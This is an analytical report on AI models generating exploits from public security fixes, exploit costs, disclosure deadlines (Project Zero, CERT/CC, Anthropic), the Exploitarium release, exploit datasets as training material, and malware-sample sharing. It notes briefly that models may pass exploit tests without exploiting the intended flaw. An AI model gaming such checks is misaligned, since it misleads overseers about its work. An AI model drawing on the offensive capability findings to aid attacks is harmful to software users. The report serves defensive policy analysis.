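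Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested the company's models on recent patches for Firefox and Windows. The most successful, Claude Mythos Preview, finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and its eighth after roughly 12 hours. These exploits worked against Firefox's JavaScript engine running by itself, which is easier to attack than a complete browser. Anthropic's public models, tested with their safeguards switched off, did much worse. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, built two Firefox exploits and no complete Windows exploit.

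By October, an attacker no longer needed access to a closed model to write exploits from public security fixes. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, publishes the code for security fixes before it ships them to users. Ament and colleagues gave the model six Firefox versions, each with only the information that was public when that version came out. The model had to build a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer, and it succeeded against all six. It had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and the fastest success took 12 hours. No provider refused or blocked the work, but the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

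Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, excluding preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, which averages at least about $17,000 for each of the six versions. A new attacker would probably pay more than $1,000 but less than that average. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a flaw that no published fix had revealed. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that the model found this flaw again in every attempt. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, which should make later attacks of this kind harder.

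Anyday Security's *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026) reports much lower costs. The company gave the same model the public advisory and patch for each of hundreds of flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The figures come from a vendor promoting a service that gives verified defenders the resulting exploits. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also announced results on the Linux kernel for its model GPT-6 Cyber.

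| Test | Model | What counted as success | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox engine | Claude Mythos Preview | Reading a secret outside the engine's protected area | 8 of 18 flaws | Not given |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Claude Mythos Preview | Full control from an ordinary account | 8 of 21 flaws | About $2,000 per exploit |
| Ament and colleagues, Firefox | GLM 5.3 | Reading a visitor's file | 6 of 6 versions | About $1,000 per version, after preparation |
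| Ament and colleagues, Chrome | GLM 5.3 | A similar attack | No success | About $100,000 in total |
| Anyday Security, four products (vendor's figures) | GLM 5.3 | At least a repeatable crash | More than 200 of "hundreds" of flaws | Median $25.42 |
| EconoTimes, on OpenAI's Linux kernel results | GPT-6 Cyber | Gaining higher privileges | 948 working exploits; 1,724 flaws reproduced | Not given |

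The costs differ so much partly because the tasks are different. An attack on a complete, current browser has to get past several protections, whereas Anyday counted flaws one at a time. Anyday also reports that 80% of its working exploits had no public counterpart, but does not say how many working exploits there were. The "more than 200" includes flaws for which the model produced only a crash. These figures also leave out the cost of failed attempts, so readers can't use them to calculate a success rate or a full cost per exploit.

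The fall in prices is clearer than any single price. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, also from a security vendor, tracked one critical flaw that models could not find in May but found for $43 in July and $4 in September. Those prices cover finding the flaw, and an attacker would still need to write an exploit for it. Open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on GLM 5.3. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at four to seven months for slightly older models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. If only the best closed model can write an exploit today, anyone who rents hardware may be able to produce it with an open-weight model next year.

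Making exploits easier to write does not lead directly to attacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) points out that someone using the Firefox exploit would still have to get people to visit the page, and that several such steps must succeed before harm occurs. Earlier in the autumn, he had argued that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM 5.3's release. By 30 October, after a run of critical flaws that some people called "Black October", he largely stood by that view but said he was nervous about it. If writing exploits is no longer the hardest step, publishing one removes less of the total work than it used to.

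### Flaws with no public solution

The tests on patched flaws all gave the model some public information. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested how models perform without it in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* They built five test environments around flaws with no specific public advisory or fix. Some were real flaws that the researchers had privately reported and developers had not yet patched, and one was a variant that the researchers constructed. Seven agent systems tried to exploit and repair the flaws. Fixed scoring programs rated the results from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

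Across the five environments, attacks scored about 0.36 on average and repairs about 0.19, though repairs scored higher in two of the five. GLM 5.3 averaged 0.593 as an attacker, almost the same as the 0.600 of the best system, which used Claude Opus 5. Models can therefore make real progress against flaws that have no published solution to copy. The researchers chose the environments from their own areas of expertise, so the averages do not describe software in general.

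On a separate set of 209 publicly disclosed flaws, three other systems succeeded in between 77% and 96% of attacks. The gap between these rates and the 0.36 can't be treated as the uplift from publication, because the two tests used different flaws, systems and scoring. Heldt and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of disclosure from the difficulty of the tasks with their data.

In one small experiment, an agent using GPT-6 Sol attempted some attacks with a hint about where in the code the flaw was, and others without it. In seven matched pairs, the hint raised one score, lowered two and made no difference to four. This is too little data to show that location hints are useless to attackers, and a finished exploit contains much more information than a location. A stronger test would give one group of agents the published exploit, withhold it from another, and ask both to attack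 slightly different versions of the same program.

Heldt and colleagues also found a reason for defenders to want more than one exploit. They examined 524 intervals during repair work in which the original exploit had stopped working. In 92 of them (18%), at least one other exploit they tried still succeeded. Many intervals came from the same sessions, and some captured unfinished repairs, so 18% is not an estimate of how often finished patches fail. But a developer who checks a patch against a single published exploit could easily think the flaw was fixed when it wasn't.

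### What one exploit still saves

If a model can rebuild a published exploit for $1,000 in a day or two, publication saves an attacker at most about that much money and time. Models will be able to rebuild many published exploits this quickly and cheaply, and the case that those exploits add little is stronger than it was in 2020.

Publication could save attackers much more when models fail to write the exploit themselves. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built no exploit for 10 of the 18 Firefox flaws or for 13 of the 21 Windows flaws. It also failed most of the ExploitGym tasks, even with standard defences switched off. Publishing a working Chrome attack of the kind that Ament and colleagues could not get for $100,000 would save an attacker at least that much, and possibly the whole cost of hiring an expert. An average cost per exploit leaves out these savings, because it covers only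 the flaws that a model managed to exploit. A research team could check what its own dataset adds by giving a current open-weight model the same flaws and seeing which exploits it can reproduce.

Publication also saves attackers time, so it helps them more than the price of generating an exploit would indicate. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, so an exploit that takes 12 to 48 hours to generate uses up part of the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible and users receiving it. Publishing the exploit on the first day saves every attacker those hours. The common rule that developers get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it does not close this gap, because a model can start working on an exploit as soon as the fix is visible.

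Anyday Security also concludes that defenders can no longer treat the absence of a public exploit as a sign that no exploit exists. Kenna's data suggest that this was never a safe assumption, since most of the flaws that attackers used between 2017 and 2020 had no known public code. Other warning signs may be losing value faster. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced a working trigger for 13 of them, and a full exploit for one rated "unlikely". Such ratings estimate what human attackers will find worth the effort, and a model greatly reduces that effort.

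### Attack collections as training material

A large collection of attacks can be used to train a model, even by someone who doesn't want to use any of the attacks directly. Developers can teach it to imitate successful examples, or have it attempt a task many times and reinforce the attempts that succeed. The second method requires a vulnerable target and a program that checks the result automatically, and people who build exploit benchmarks such as ExploitGym produce both. Some developers release these environments for training as well as testing, in the hope that defenders will benefit.

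A collection can be worth far more to an attacker than any one exploit in it. Generating 1,000 working exploits would cost about $25,000 at Anyday's median cost, or about $2 million at the average cost in Anthropic's Windows test. Checking them takes more work, because a model may pass the test without exploiting the intended flaw. Xiao and colleagues rebuilt each Windows exploit and ran it on a fresh machine, had a model look for cheating, and used both a model and manual inspection to remove duplicate Firefox exploits. Anyone who downloads a verified dataset benefits from these checks without having to do them.

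The largest AI companies have little need for that help. If OpenAI's model can produce 948 working exploits for one product, the company can make its own training examples. A published collection should matter more to a small group that has an open-weight model and some money for training but cannot afford to generate and check thousands of attacks. It would also help a small defensive company in the same position.

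How much a model would gain from the data is much less certain than how much the data would cost. None of the exploit-writing tests described here compared a model trained on a published collection with a copy that was not. Heldt and colleagues withhold their tasks partly because future models might learn the solutions, but their concern is contamination. Memorised exploits could also be dangerous where flaws remain unpatched, as they often do for years in the slower-moving products in Kenna's data. The greater concern is that a model could learn a general skill from the examples and apply it to other flaws.

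Researchers could test whether training on verified attacks helps a model only with similar flaws or more broadly. They could train one copy of an open-weight model on a collection of these attacks and another on a similar amount of ordinary programming work, then test both on flaws that nobody had disclosed when training ended. If only the first copy improved, and only on flaws resembling those in the collection, the uplift would be narrow. If it also improved on unrelated programs, that would be a much stronger reason to restrict such datasets.

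The same experiment should measure repairs, because attacking ability can improve more than defensive ability. On the 209 disclosed flaws that Heldt and colleagues used, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 201 attacks and 178 repairs, compared with 161 attacks and 175 repairs for GPT-5.3-Codex in the same agent software. The comparison does not show what caused the difference, which cannot be traced to any training dataset, but it is a reason to doubt that practice material helps attackers and defenders equally.

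Removing the finished exploits from a dataset would stop attackers from copying them and models from imitating them. A model could still practice by generating its own attempts, as long as it has the vulnerable program and the automatic check for whether an exploit works.

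## What do vulnerability disclosure rules say about publishing exploits?

Someone who finds a flaw in another company's software can publish it at once (full disclosure), report it privately and publish later (coordinated disclosure), or never publish it (non-disclosure). Decades of argument over these approaches have produced written policies with deadlines and exceptions, and teams that publish attack datasets now borrow from these policies. The policies are changing quickly because AI models have undermined some of their assumptions. Google and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines in November 2026.

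### The case for each approach

Supporters of full disclosure argue that users can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about, and that attackers may already know about it. In 2000 CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports from finders to vendors, decided to publish flaws 45 days after they were reported to it. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, objected in Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days".

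Immediate publication was also a response to how vendors treated people who reported flaws privately. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the Go programming language, recalls in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that well-meaning researchers often faced legal threats or prosecution. Valsorda credits the full disclosure movement with showing the industry that this was counterproductive. The later bargain was partly that finders would report privately first and vendors would stop going after them.

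The best argument for non-disclosure is that many more people can use a published description of a flaw than could have found the flaw themselves. Staying silent after a fix is released also protects users who have not installed it. Bilge and Dumitras measured a surge in attacks after flaws became public, which is consistent with this argument, though their study could not show what caused the surge. Some vendors still run reporting programmes that forbid finders to publish. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, VulnCheck will not take part in them.

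Keeping a flaw secret works only if nobody else finds it, and a vendor that expects it to stay secret has little reason to fix it quickly. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products, concluded that attackers find the same flaws often enough to matter. Before the team existed, its researchers had spent more than a decade reporting flaws privately and letting vendors choose the publication date. Google Project Zero (2019), an FAQ last revised in July 2025, reports that many fixes took over six months and some never came.

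Coordinated disclosure with a deadline is meant to give users a fix before attackers get the details, without letting the vendor decide when those details are published. By July 2025, Project Zero had set deadlines for 2,131 flaws and had published 95 of them (4.5%) before users could get a fix. It also reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. The team that runs the policy chose these examples, and there is no comparison group, but the change is large compared with earlier fixes, which took over six months.

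### Project Zero's timetable

Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* applied from 2021 until November 2026. It worked as follows:

1. The team sent the vendor a technical description of the flaw, which started a 90-day clock.
2. If the vendor released a fix within 90 days, the team waited another 30 days for users to install it and then published the details. A fix on day 47 meant publication on day 77.
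3. If there was no fix by day 90, the team published anyway. A vendor that promised a fix within another 14 days could ask for a grace period, and publication then moved to day 120.
4. If attackers were already using the flaw, the vendor had seven days instead of 90.

The extra 30 days were a concession to people who feared opportunistic attacks soon after publication. Willis (2021), who led the team, still thought that publishing details helped defenders more than attackers.

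In July 2025, the team also began publishing a notice within about a week of each report. The notice lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis explained that a fix often has to pass through several companies. A chip maker may fix a driver long before the phone makers that use it send the fix to their customers. Phone makers that see the notice know to ask about the problem.

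Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the added pressure on vendors but worried that a notice that didn't indicate severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. However, the notices embarrass Google too. On 3 November, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026) listed six unfixed flaws that were past their deadline, five of them in Google's own Android or Pixel products.

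On 13 November 2026, the team replaced the whole scheme with a fixed deadline. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that the team would publish details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a fix existed. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The new policy has no grace period and no separate wait for users to install the fix. The team still makes exceptions for flaws that attackers are using, flaws that others have already published, and cases where the vendor asks for publication. It will also make rare exceptions for hardware, as it did for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

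Silvanovich gives two main reasons for dropping the 30-day wait. Attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the wait creates a false sense of secrecy. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed.

The first stage of the new policy is less strict than it looks. A flaw fixed on day 47 now becomes public on day 90, 13 days later than under the old rule. Vendors that fix flaws late lose the most. Users now have seven days to install a fix released on day 83, instead of 30.

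The later stages are much stricter. Of the 57 closed reports on the November list, 38 took vendors more than 30 days and 21 took more than 60. At that speed, two-thirds of these flaws would become public without a fix under the 30-day rule. Vendors may be pacing themselves to their current deadline, though, and the new policy is meant to make them faster. The developers of FreeType, a free library for displaying fonts, closed four reports within four days each.

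### Other deadlines

CERT/CC (2000) introduced its 45-day rule in October 2000, and CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still uses the same limit, which applies whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are using the flaw or the threat is especially serious, and later if the solution requires a change to a technical standard or the core of an operating system. Before publication, it shares the report with vendors and others who can help, sometimes including operators of critical infrastructure. It considers 45 days already hard for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter limit would help.

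Anthropic's models find many flaws in other people's software. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the disclosure limit from 90 days to 30 for severe flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic will still wait after a patch before publishing full technical details, but for 30 days instead of 45.

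| Policy | Publication if there is no fix | Publication if a fix comes first | If attackers are using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Day 90, with a possible 14-day grace period | 30 days after the fix | 7-day deadline |
| Google Project Zero, from 13 November 2026 | Day 90, falling to 60 and then 30 | The same day as without a fix | Google's general policy, with a 7-day deadline |
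| CERT/CC | Day 45 | Day 45 | Probably sooner |
| Anthropic, for reports from January 2027 | Day 30 for severe flaws, day 45 for others | Full details 30 days after the patch | 7-day deadline |
| VulnCheck | Day 120, with no extensions | A published patch counts as disclosure | 7-day deadline |

### The flaw's existence, its details and a working exploit

A deadline sets when a finder may publish, but the effect of publishing depends on what the finder reveals. Project Zero treats disclosing that a flaw exists as nearly harmless. All complex software has flaws, so an attacker learns little from hearing that someone has reported one in Android's media software. This is a good argument that a single notice does little harm, but a long list may reveal more. More than half of the open reports in early November concerned Apple's image codecs, the code that reads picture files, so an attacker could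 reasonably infer that this code was a good place to search.

The technical details stay private until the deadline. Project Zero publishes them even after a fix because it believes attackers will reconstruct them from the patch anyway, while most defenders lack the resources for the same analysis. Defenders can use the details to check that the fix works or to protect systems they can't update yet.

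Project Zero releases proof-of-concept code along with the details of a vulnerability. It argues that seeing what an exploit might look like helps defenders detect attacks and decide which patches to install first. It considers the risk small because the code usually covers one step of an attack that needs several, and anyone able to build the rest could have built a similar attack without it. The Record's *Google's Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure rules to add patch cushion* describes the published code as deliberately weakened, but adds that it often gave attackers a basic frame for more advanced exploits.

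Project Zero's argument about missing steps holds only if those steps are hard. The tests with GLM 5.3 showed that an open-weight model can now do much of that work at modest cost, so partial code may be closer to a working exploit than it was when Project Zero made the argument. But the same models can often start from the patch alone, so partial code may also save less work than it used to. Project Zero distinguishes its usual partial code from a "full chain" exploit, which contains every step and which it concedes criminals may quickly reuse. Its defence of partial code does not cover the many exploits in AI safety datasets that are complete for the program they target because the benchmark needs a clear success to score.

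### Two disputes over exploit code

In March 2021, attackers were breaking into Microsoft Exchange mail servers through flaws that Microsoft had patched on 2 March. About a week after the patch, the Vietnamese researcher Nguyen Jang posted exploit code for the flaws on GitHub, a code-sharing site owned by Microsoft. The code needed small fixes before it would run. GitHub removed it within hours, saying it was for a recently disclosed flaw that attackers were actively exploiting.

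Critics objected that GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had removed a researcher's exploit for a Microsoft product even though a patch was available. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher known for stopping the WannaCry attack, replied that more than 50,000 Exchange servers were still unpatched. Coordinated disclosure normally permits publication after a patch, which supports the critics, but this patch had been out for only a few days and attackers were already exploiting the flaw.

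GitHub published new rules in June 2021 after asking for comments. The rules explicitly allow exploits, malware and other dual-use material posted for research, but prohibit using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm. If an ongoing attack uses GitHub to deliver malicious code, GitHub may restrict that code, usually by requiring people to log in and only as a last resort by removing it. The rules therefore depend more on how people are using an exploit on the site than on how dangerous it could be. They do not require anyone to warn the software's developers before posting an exploit.

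In June 2026, a researcher using the name "bikini" posted about 15 exploits on GitHub without such a warning. The collection, called Exploitarium, grew to more than 30 within days and covered the Linux kernel, the VLC media player, the file archiver 7-Zip and other open-source projects. The researcher reported using OpenAI's models to automate the search for flaws by feeding programs malformed data until something broke.

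Poireault (2026), in *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits*, asked the researcher, bikini, why they had released the exploits. Bikini had used coordinated disclosure before, but thought live exploits were the best way to draw people into security research and teach them. Bikini argued that a write-up of an old flaw is less interesting, and that learners have to install outdated software before they can try it.

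Waiting for fixes would have kept nearly all of the educational value, since installing an old version of a program is only a small inconvenience and many security courses ask students to do it. Instead, the maintainers learned of the flaws at the same time as everyone else and had to write fixes while working exploits were public.

The most serious flaw was in libssh2, a library for making secure connections, and could let an attacker run code remotely. Ethan Andrews, a security analyst who examined the collection, told Poireault that attackers were exploiting the flaw. By early July the fix was in the development version, but the maintainers had not released it to users. It's unclear how much Exploitarium contributed to the attacks, because another researcher, Tristan Madani, had separately reported the flaw to VulnCheck. Defenders got some use out of the collection because Andrews wrote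 44 detection rules in response to it, but its release also meant they needed the rules sooner.

### Does a 90-day window still protect anyone?

Madani and bikini found the same flaw independently, and the security analyst Himanshu Anand argues that this now happens all the time. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports his view that a 90-day disclosure window depends on four assumptions: the finder is probably alone, anyone else will take time to find the flaw, the vendor has a head start on the fix, and attackers need days or weeks to turn that fix into an exploit.

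Anand offers a case against each. When he reported a flaw that let people buy from an online store without paying, he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. He used a language model to turn a patch for React, a popular tool for building websites, into an exploit in 30 minutes. In May 2026, the finder of a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag agreed on a five-day embargo with the companies and volunteers who distribute Linux. Someone else published details of part of the flaw within hours, before any distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft saw attacks within a day.

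These cases don't all bear on the same part of the timetable. The speed of the React exploit undermines the argument for the 30-day wait after a fix, which Project Zero has now dropped. It isn't relevant to the first 90 days, when there is usually no patch for attackers to study. The argument against the 90 days depends on how often other people find the same flaw before the vendor fixes it.

There is less evidence on that question. The online store's flaw was easy to exploit and reporting it could earn a reward, so more people probably found it than would find a typical flaw. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve, but gives no rate. The React exploit was also relatively simple, since it could make a site unavailable but not take control of it. Full attacks on a browser took GLM 5.3 at least 12 hours.

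Valsorda goes further than Anand, arguing that maintainers no longer owe finders a quick response. They once did because finders offered rare insight and kept quiet about it, but maintainers and attackers can now ask a model to look for flaws, so neither the insight nor the secrecy is worth much. Valsorda thinks the scarce resource is the work of sorting real flaws from false ones, and that an unfamiliar outsider can't help much with it. Open-source projects have a further problem because they often write their fixes in public. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a similar argument by Anil Madhavapeddy, that AI agents can turn such public clues into exploits before an embargo ends.

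The best reply is that publishing an unfixed flaw in a small project may give attackers something that none of them had. A model could find a flaw in almost any program, but someone has to point it at that program first. Holt (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, argues that popular projects are likely to get many such scans and small ones may get none. Holt asks for only a few days, rather than 90, to test the repair and prepare a release. Stanley (2026), who handles reports for large projects, replied in the same discussion that the volume of reports was already straining their private process. Both are probably right about their own projects, which suggests that one deadline will not suit all software.

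The vendors that Project Zero consulted also warned that if the deadline is too short, they may rush to fix flaws that have a deadline and neglect worse flaws that don't. They said some vendors may decide that they cannot meet it and stop trying, and that an immediate cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. Silvanovich accepts that delay still has some benefit in the short term, which is why the team is cutting the limit in stages. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues more generally in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process based on people and trust.

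Few people on either side want finders to publish every flaw as soon as they find it. Anand mainly wants vendors to fix critical flaws immediately, and Anthropic will send a suggested patch with its reports where it can. They disagree with Holt about how many days a vendor needs, which depends on how fast the vendor can test and ship a fix. The case for shorter deadlines is strong for popular software that can update itself within days, but much weaker for small projects and for equipment such as industrial controllers, where Anthropic will still agree on a longer timetable with the vendor.

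### What dataset authors borrow

The simplest rule to borrow is to include only flaws that developers have already patched. This ensures that users have some way to protect themselves, but Kenna's data showed that organisations can take years to install a fix. A dataset team could therefore also check how quickly people update the affected program.

Some teams report what they find before they release anything, as Heldt and colleagues did with the unpatched flaws they found. Reporting is harder for a team that has found hundreds of flaws, because a small project may not have the staff to read so many reports. Anthropic agrees on a manageable pace with maintainers before it sends them a large batch of reports, and a team building a dataset could do the same.

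For malicious agent skills, the nearest equivalent of a patch is removal from the registry. Liu and colleagues reported the 157 skills they had confirmed, and the registries removed most of them within 30 days. Publishing a dataset only after removal avoids directing readers to a skill they could still install by mistake. But while a patch makes the original exploit fail on every machine that installs it, removal leaves installed copies in place, and an attacker can upload the same skill again under another name.

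A team that waits for a registry to remove skills also needs to decide what to do if the registry never replies. Waiting indefinitely lets the registry control the publication date, as vendors did before Project Zero set deadlines. After a fixed period, the team can at least warn users which skills to uninstall by publishing the skills' names and hashes while withholding the files, much as Project Zero announces a flaw before it releases the details.

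Disclosure policies also deal with flaws one at a time, but a dataset releases many attacks together. If 499 of 500 flaws have patches, publishing the full set still exposes users of the unpatched software. The team can delay everything until the last patch arrives, or release the other 499 and add the last one later. Leaving one out at first weakens the test very little, and it keeps one slow vendor from delaying the whole dataset.

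## How have malware researchers shared live samples?

Disclosure deadlines help little against malware that uses no software flaw, so people who collect malware have to limit the danger in other ways. Some control who can download live files, which still do harm when run. Others publish only measurements, hashes or disarmed copies.

### Who can download live files

VirusShare was the largest public malware collection known to Joyce and colleagues when they wrote the EMBER2024 paper. They counted 41,680,896 files, although Švec, Balogh and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-Based Dataset for Training PE Malware Detection Models*, had already put the total at about 50 million. People request access by emailing an administrator, who reviews the request and may send an invitation. VirusShare says it serves researchers, incident responders and "the morbidly curious", so applicants do not seem to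 need a professional reason. It can revoke anyone's access, but they can keep the files they have already downloaded.

VirusShare distributes its files in zip archives that all have the same password, which it prints on its home page, so the password prevents accidents but not misuse. It also shares large batches as torrents, which users copy from one another's computers. VirusShare (2020) explains that there is no practical way to remove a file from a batch after sharing it, even if the file turns out to be harmless. The same would apply to a file that VirusShare regretted releasing.

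MalShare, a volunteer project, is easier to join. It gives out free keys that allow 2,000 requests a day, including downloads. By September 2026 it had 10.8 million files and 75,093 registered users, according to its *Platform Statistics*.

VirusTotal accepts files from anyone, but only paying users can download samples. VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) describes the original exchange, in which people submitted suspicious files and got back the verdicts of several antivirus products, while the antivirus companies got new samples. VirusTotal's *Historic Terms of Service* (2021) prohibited users from republishing or distributing material from the service. A laboratory that pays can study a huge number of recent files, but it can't share them with another laboratory that wants to check its results.

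MalwareBazaar, run by the Swiss company abuse.ch, specialises in new malware. abuse.ch's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* asks contributors not to upload anything more than 10 days old, or any worms or file infectors, which spread by copying themselves. It reports more than 1.1 million samples. MalwareBazaar was once much more permissive about how people could use its data. An older version of the FAQ put the data under CC0, a public-domain licence, and allowed any use, including resale. The main restriction was that nobody could use the site to spread malware or infect devices maliciously.

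In *Community First* (2024), abuse.ch announced that it would end this open access and require everyone to log in from 30 June 2025. A few users were sending so many requests that the site often stopped responding, and most of them contributed nothing in return. People can log in with an existing Google, GitHub, LinkedIn or X account, which makes it easier to limit heavy users but would hardly stop an attacker.

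abuse.ch's *Terms of Use* (2025), last updated in October 2026, now allow free use of MalwareBazaar only for non-profit purposes and within limits, with exceptions for major contributors. Companies may have to pay. The terms also prohibit people from using the data to train or improve any AI model without written consent from abuse.ch's partner, Spamhaus. Read literally, this covers a malware detector built with machine learning, which is what many academic users want to make. Researchers who plan to publish a dataset built on someone else's collection should expect that the terms may change before anyone tries to reproduce it.

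Under its *RTTL License Agreement* (2020), the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) lets only members use its shared threat data, and each must register as a tester, a vendor or an academic. AMTSO therefore has far more control than VirusShare over who receives its data, but outsiders can't check results that depend on that data.

### What research can do without live files

*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) published measurements of 1.1 million Windows programs, such as each file's size, the Windows functions it uses and how often each byte value occurs. Anderson and Roth withheld the programs themselves because copyright protects many of the harmless ones, VirusTotal forbids resharing, and a large set of live malware could be dangerous for machine-learning researchers who were not used to handling it.

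Anyone can train a detector on these measurements without risk of infection. But training a detector that learns directly from a file's raw bytes requires the file itself. Anderson and Roth found that their own detector outperformed one of this kind, MalConv, but a reader would have to get the programs elsewhere to repeat the MalConv half of the comparison.

The choice of measurements also becomes outdated. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues added details of a file's digital signature and of errors that occur when software reads the file's structure. Nobody can work these out for the 2018 programs from the published measurements alone.

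Even so, measurements were enough for a great deal of research. By 2025 more than 600 publications had cited EMBER, and teachers were using it in courses from high school to graduate school. Švec and colleagues counted 261 citations for EMBER in early 2023 and 32 for SOREL-20M, which offers disarmed files as well as measurements. Many researchers can therefore manage without disarmed files, but the gap in citations doesn't show that the files were of little use. EMBER came out more than two years earlier, and SOREL-20M is awkwardly large. Harang and Rudd needed about 175 gigabytes of disk space, and a similar amount of memory, to train one of their two baseline detectors on it.

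Hashes let a later team rebuild a dataset as long as someone still holds the files. *RS-Del* (2023), a study of how to make malware detectors harder to fool, aimed to replicate earlier work whose files had never been published. It used the published hashes to obtain the malicious files from VirusShare.

*MOTIF* (Joyce, Amlani and colleagues, 2021) had less success. The team read thousands of reports by 14 security organisations and recorded the hashes of 4,369 malicious files that human analysts had assigned to a malware family, a group of programs derived from the same source code. The organisations had published only hashes, to avoid spreading live malware, and the team could not obtain many of the files. The team also excluded files that were not Windows programs, which left 3,095 in the final dataset.

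Joyce and colleagues disarmed the *MOTIF* files as SOREL-20M had, by setting the same two header values to zero, and trained a raw-byte detector on them. It identified the correct family 48.7% of the time, compared with 4.79% for random guessing and 72.4% for a detector that used EMBER's measurements. Researchers can therefore train a raw-byte model on disarmed files, which they could not do with EMBER. The experiment doesn't show whether disarming lowered the detector's accuracy, because the team did not train the same model on intact files.

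Disarming can also spoil an experiment by leaving the same mark on every malicious file. If the harmless files in a dataset are intact, a raw-byte detector can score well just by checking for the two values set to zero. This could happen with *Binary-30K* (2025), which combines 365 disarmed files from SOREL-20M with ordinary programs. Zeroing the same values in the harmless files would remove the difference. More seriously, nobody can run a disarmed file to see what it does, and some malware hides its code until it runs.

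| Collection | What it offers | Who can get it | Main limit for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusShare | Live files | People whose request an administrator approves | No harmless files for comparison |
| MalShare | Live files | Anyone with a free key | Some files are not malicious |
| VirusTotal | Live files and scan results | Paying users, for downloads | Users may not pass files on |
| MalwareBazaar | Live files, new when uploaded | Anyone who logs in, within limits | AI training needs written consent |
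| EMBER | Measurements and hashes | Anyone | No raw-byte methods or new measurements |
| SOREL-20M | Measurements and disarmed malware | Anyone | Files do not run; no harmless files |
| MOTIF | Disarmed malware with expert labels | Anyone | Files do not run; no harmless files |
| EMBER2024 | Measurements, hashes and download code | Anyone, but the originals require a VirusTotal key | Raw files are out of reach without a key |

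### The harmless files are harder to share

Copyright has made it easier to share malware than ordinary software. Malware authors are unlikely to sue, but a company that sells a program may object if researchers give it away. SOREL-20M left out its harmless files for this reason. In the EMBER2024 paper, the original EMBER team writes that it is "still legally unable" to provide its harmless files.

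Researchers who want to measure false alarms therefore have to collect ordinary programs themselves, and each team does it differently. *RS-Del* used programs from a virtual machine and assumed they were harmless. Two teams that test the same detector on the same malware can report different results because they chose different harmless programs.

Poorly chosen harmless training files can make a malware detector unreliable. Anderson and Roth describe a detector from Adobe whose harmless training files came mostly from Windows itself. Other researchers suspected that it had learned to tell Windows components from everything else, rather than safe programs from malicious ones. On the EMBER test set, it raised a very large number of false alarms and missed much of the malware.

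Small sets of harmless files also make false-alarm rates hard to measure. *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models* (Chawla and Prasad, 2026) tested detectors on 120 recent malicious files from MalwareBazaar and 28 harmless ones. With 28 files, a single mistake produces a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. Many practical uses need a rate below 0.1%, which takes thousands of harmless files to measure. EMBER2024 has 303,000 harmless files in its test set but shares only their measurements and hashes.

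Sharing agent skills poses a similar problem, because the licences of some sources kept Wang and colleagues from republishing complete packages in *MaliciousSkillBench*. A team that wants varied harmless skills in its benchmark may have to spend time getting permission to share them.

### Does Sophos's defence of SOREL-20M hold up?

The security company Sophos released the malware dataset SOREL-20M with ReversingLabs and published an unusually full argument for doing so. Sophos AI's *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* accepts that a skilled attacker might learn techniques from the files or build tools with them. It argues that the benefit to defenders is much greater because the files are hard to reactivate, attackers have easier sources, the malware is old, and antivirus products will recognise it.

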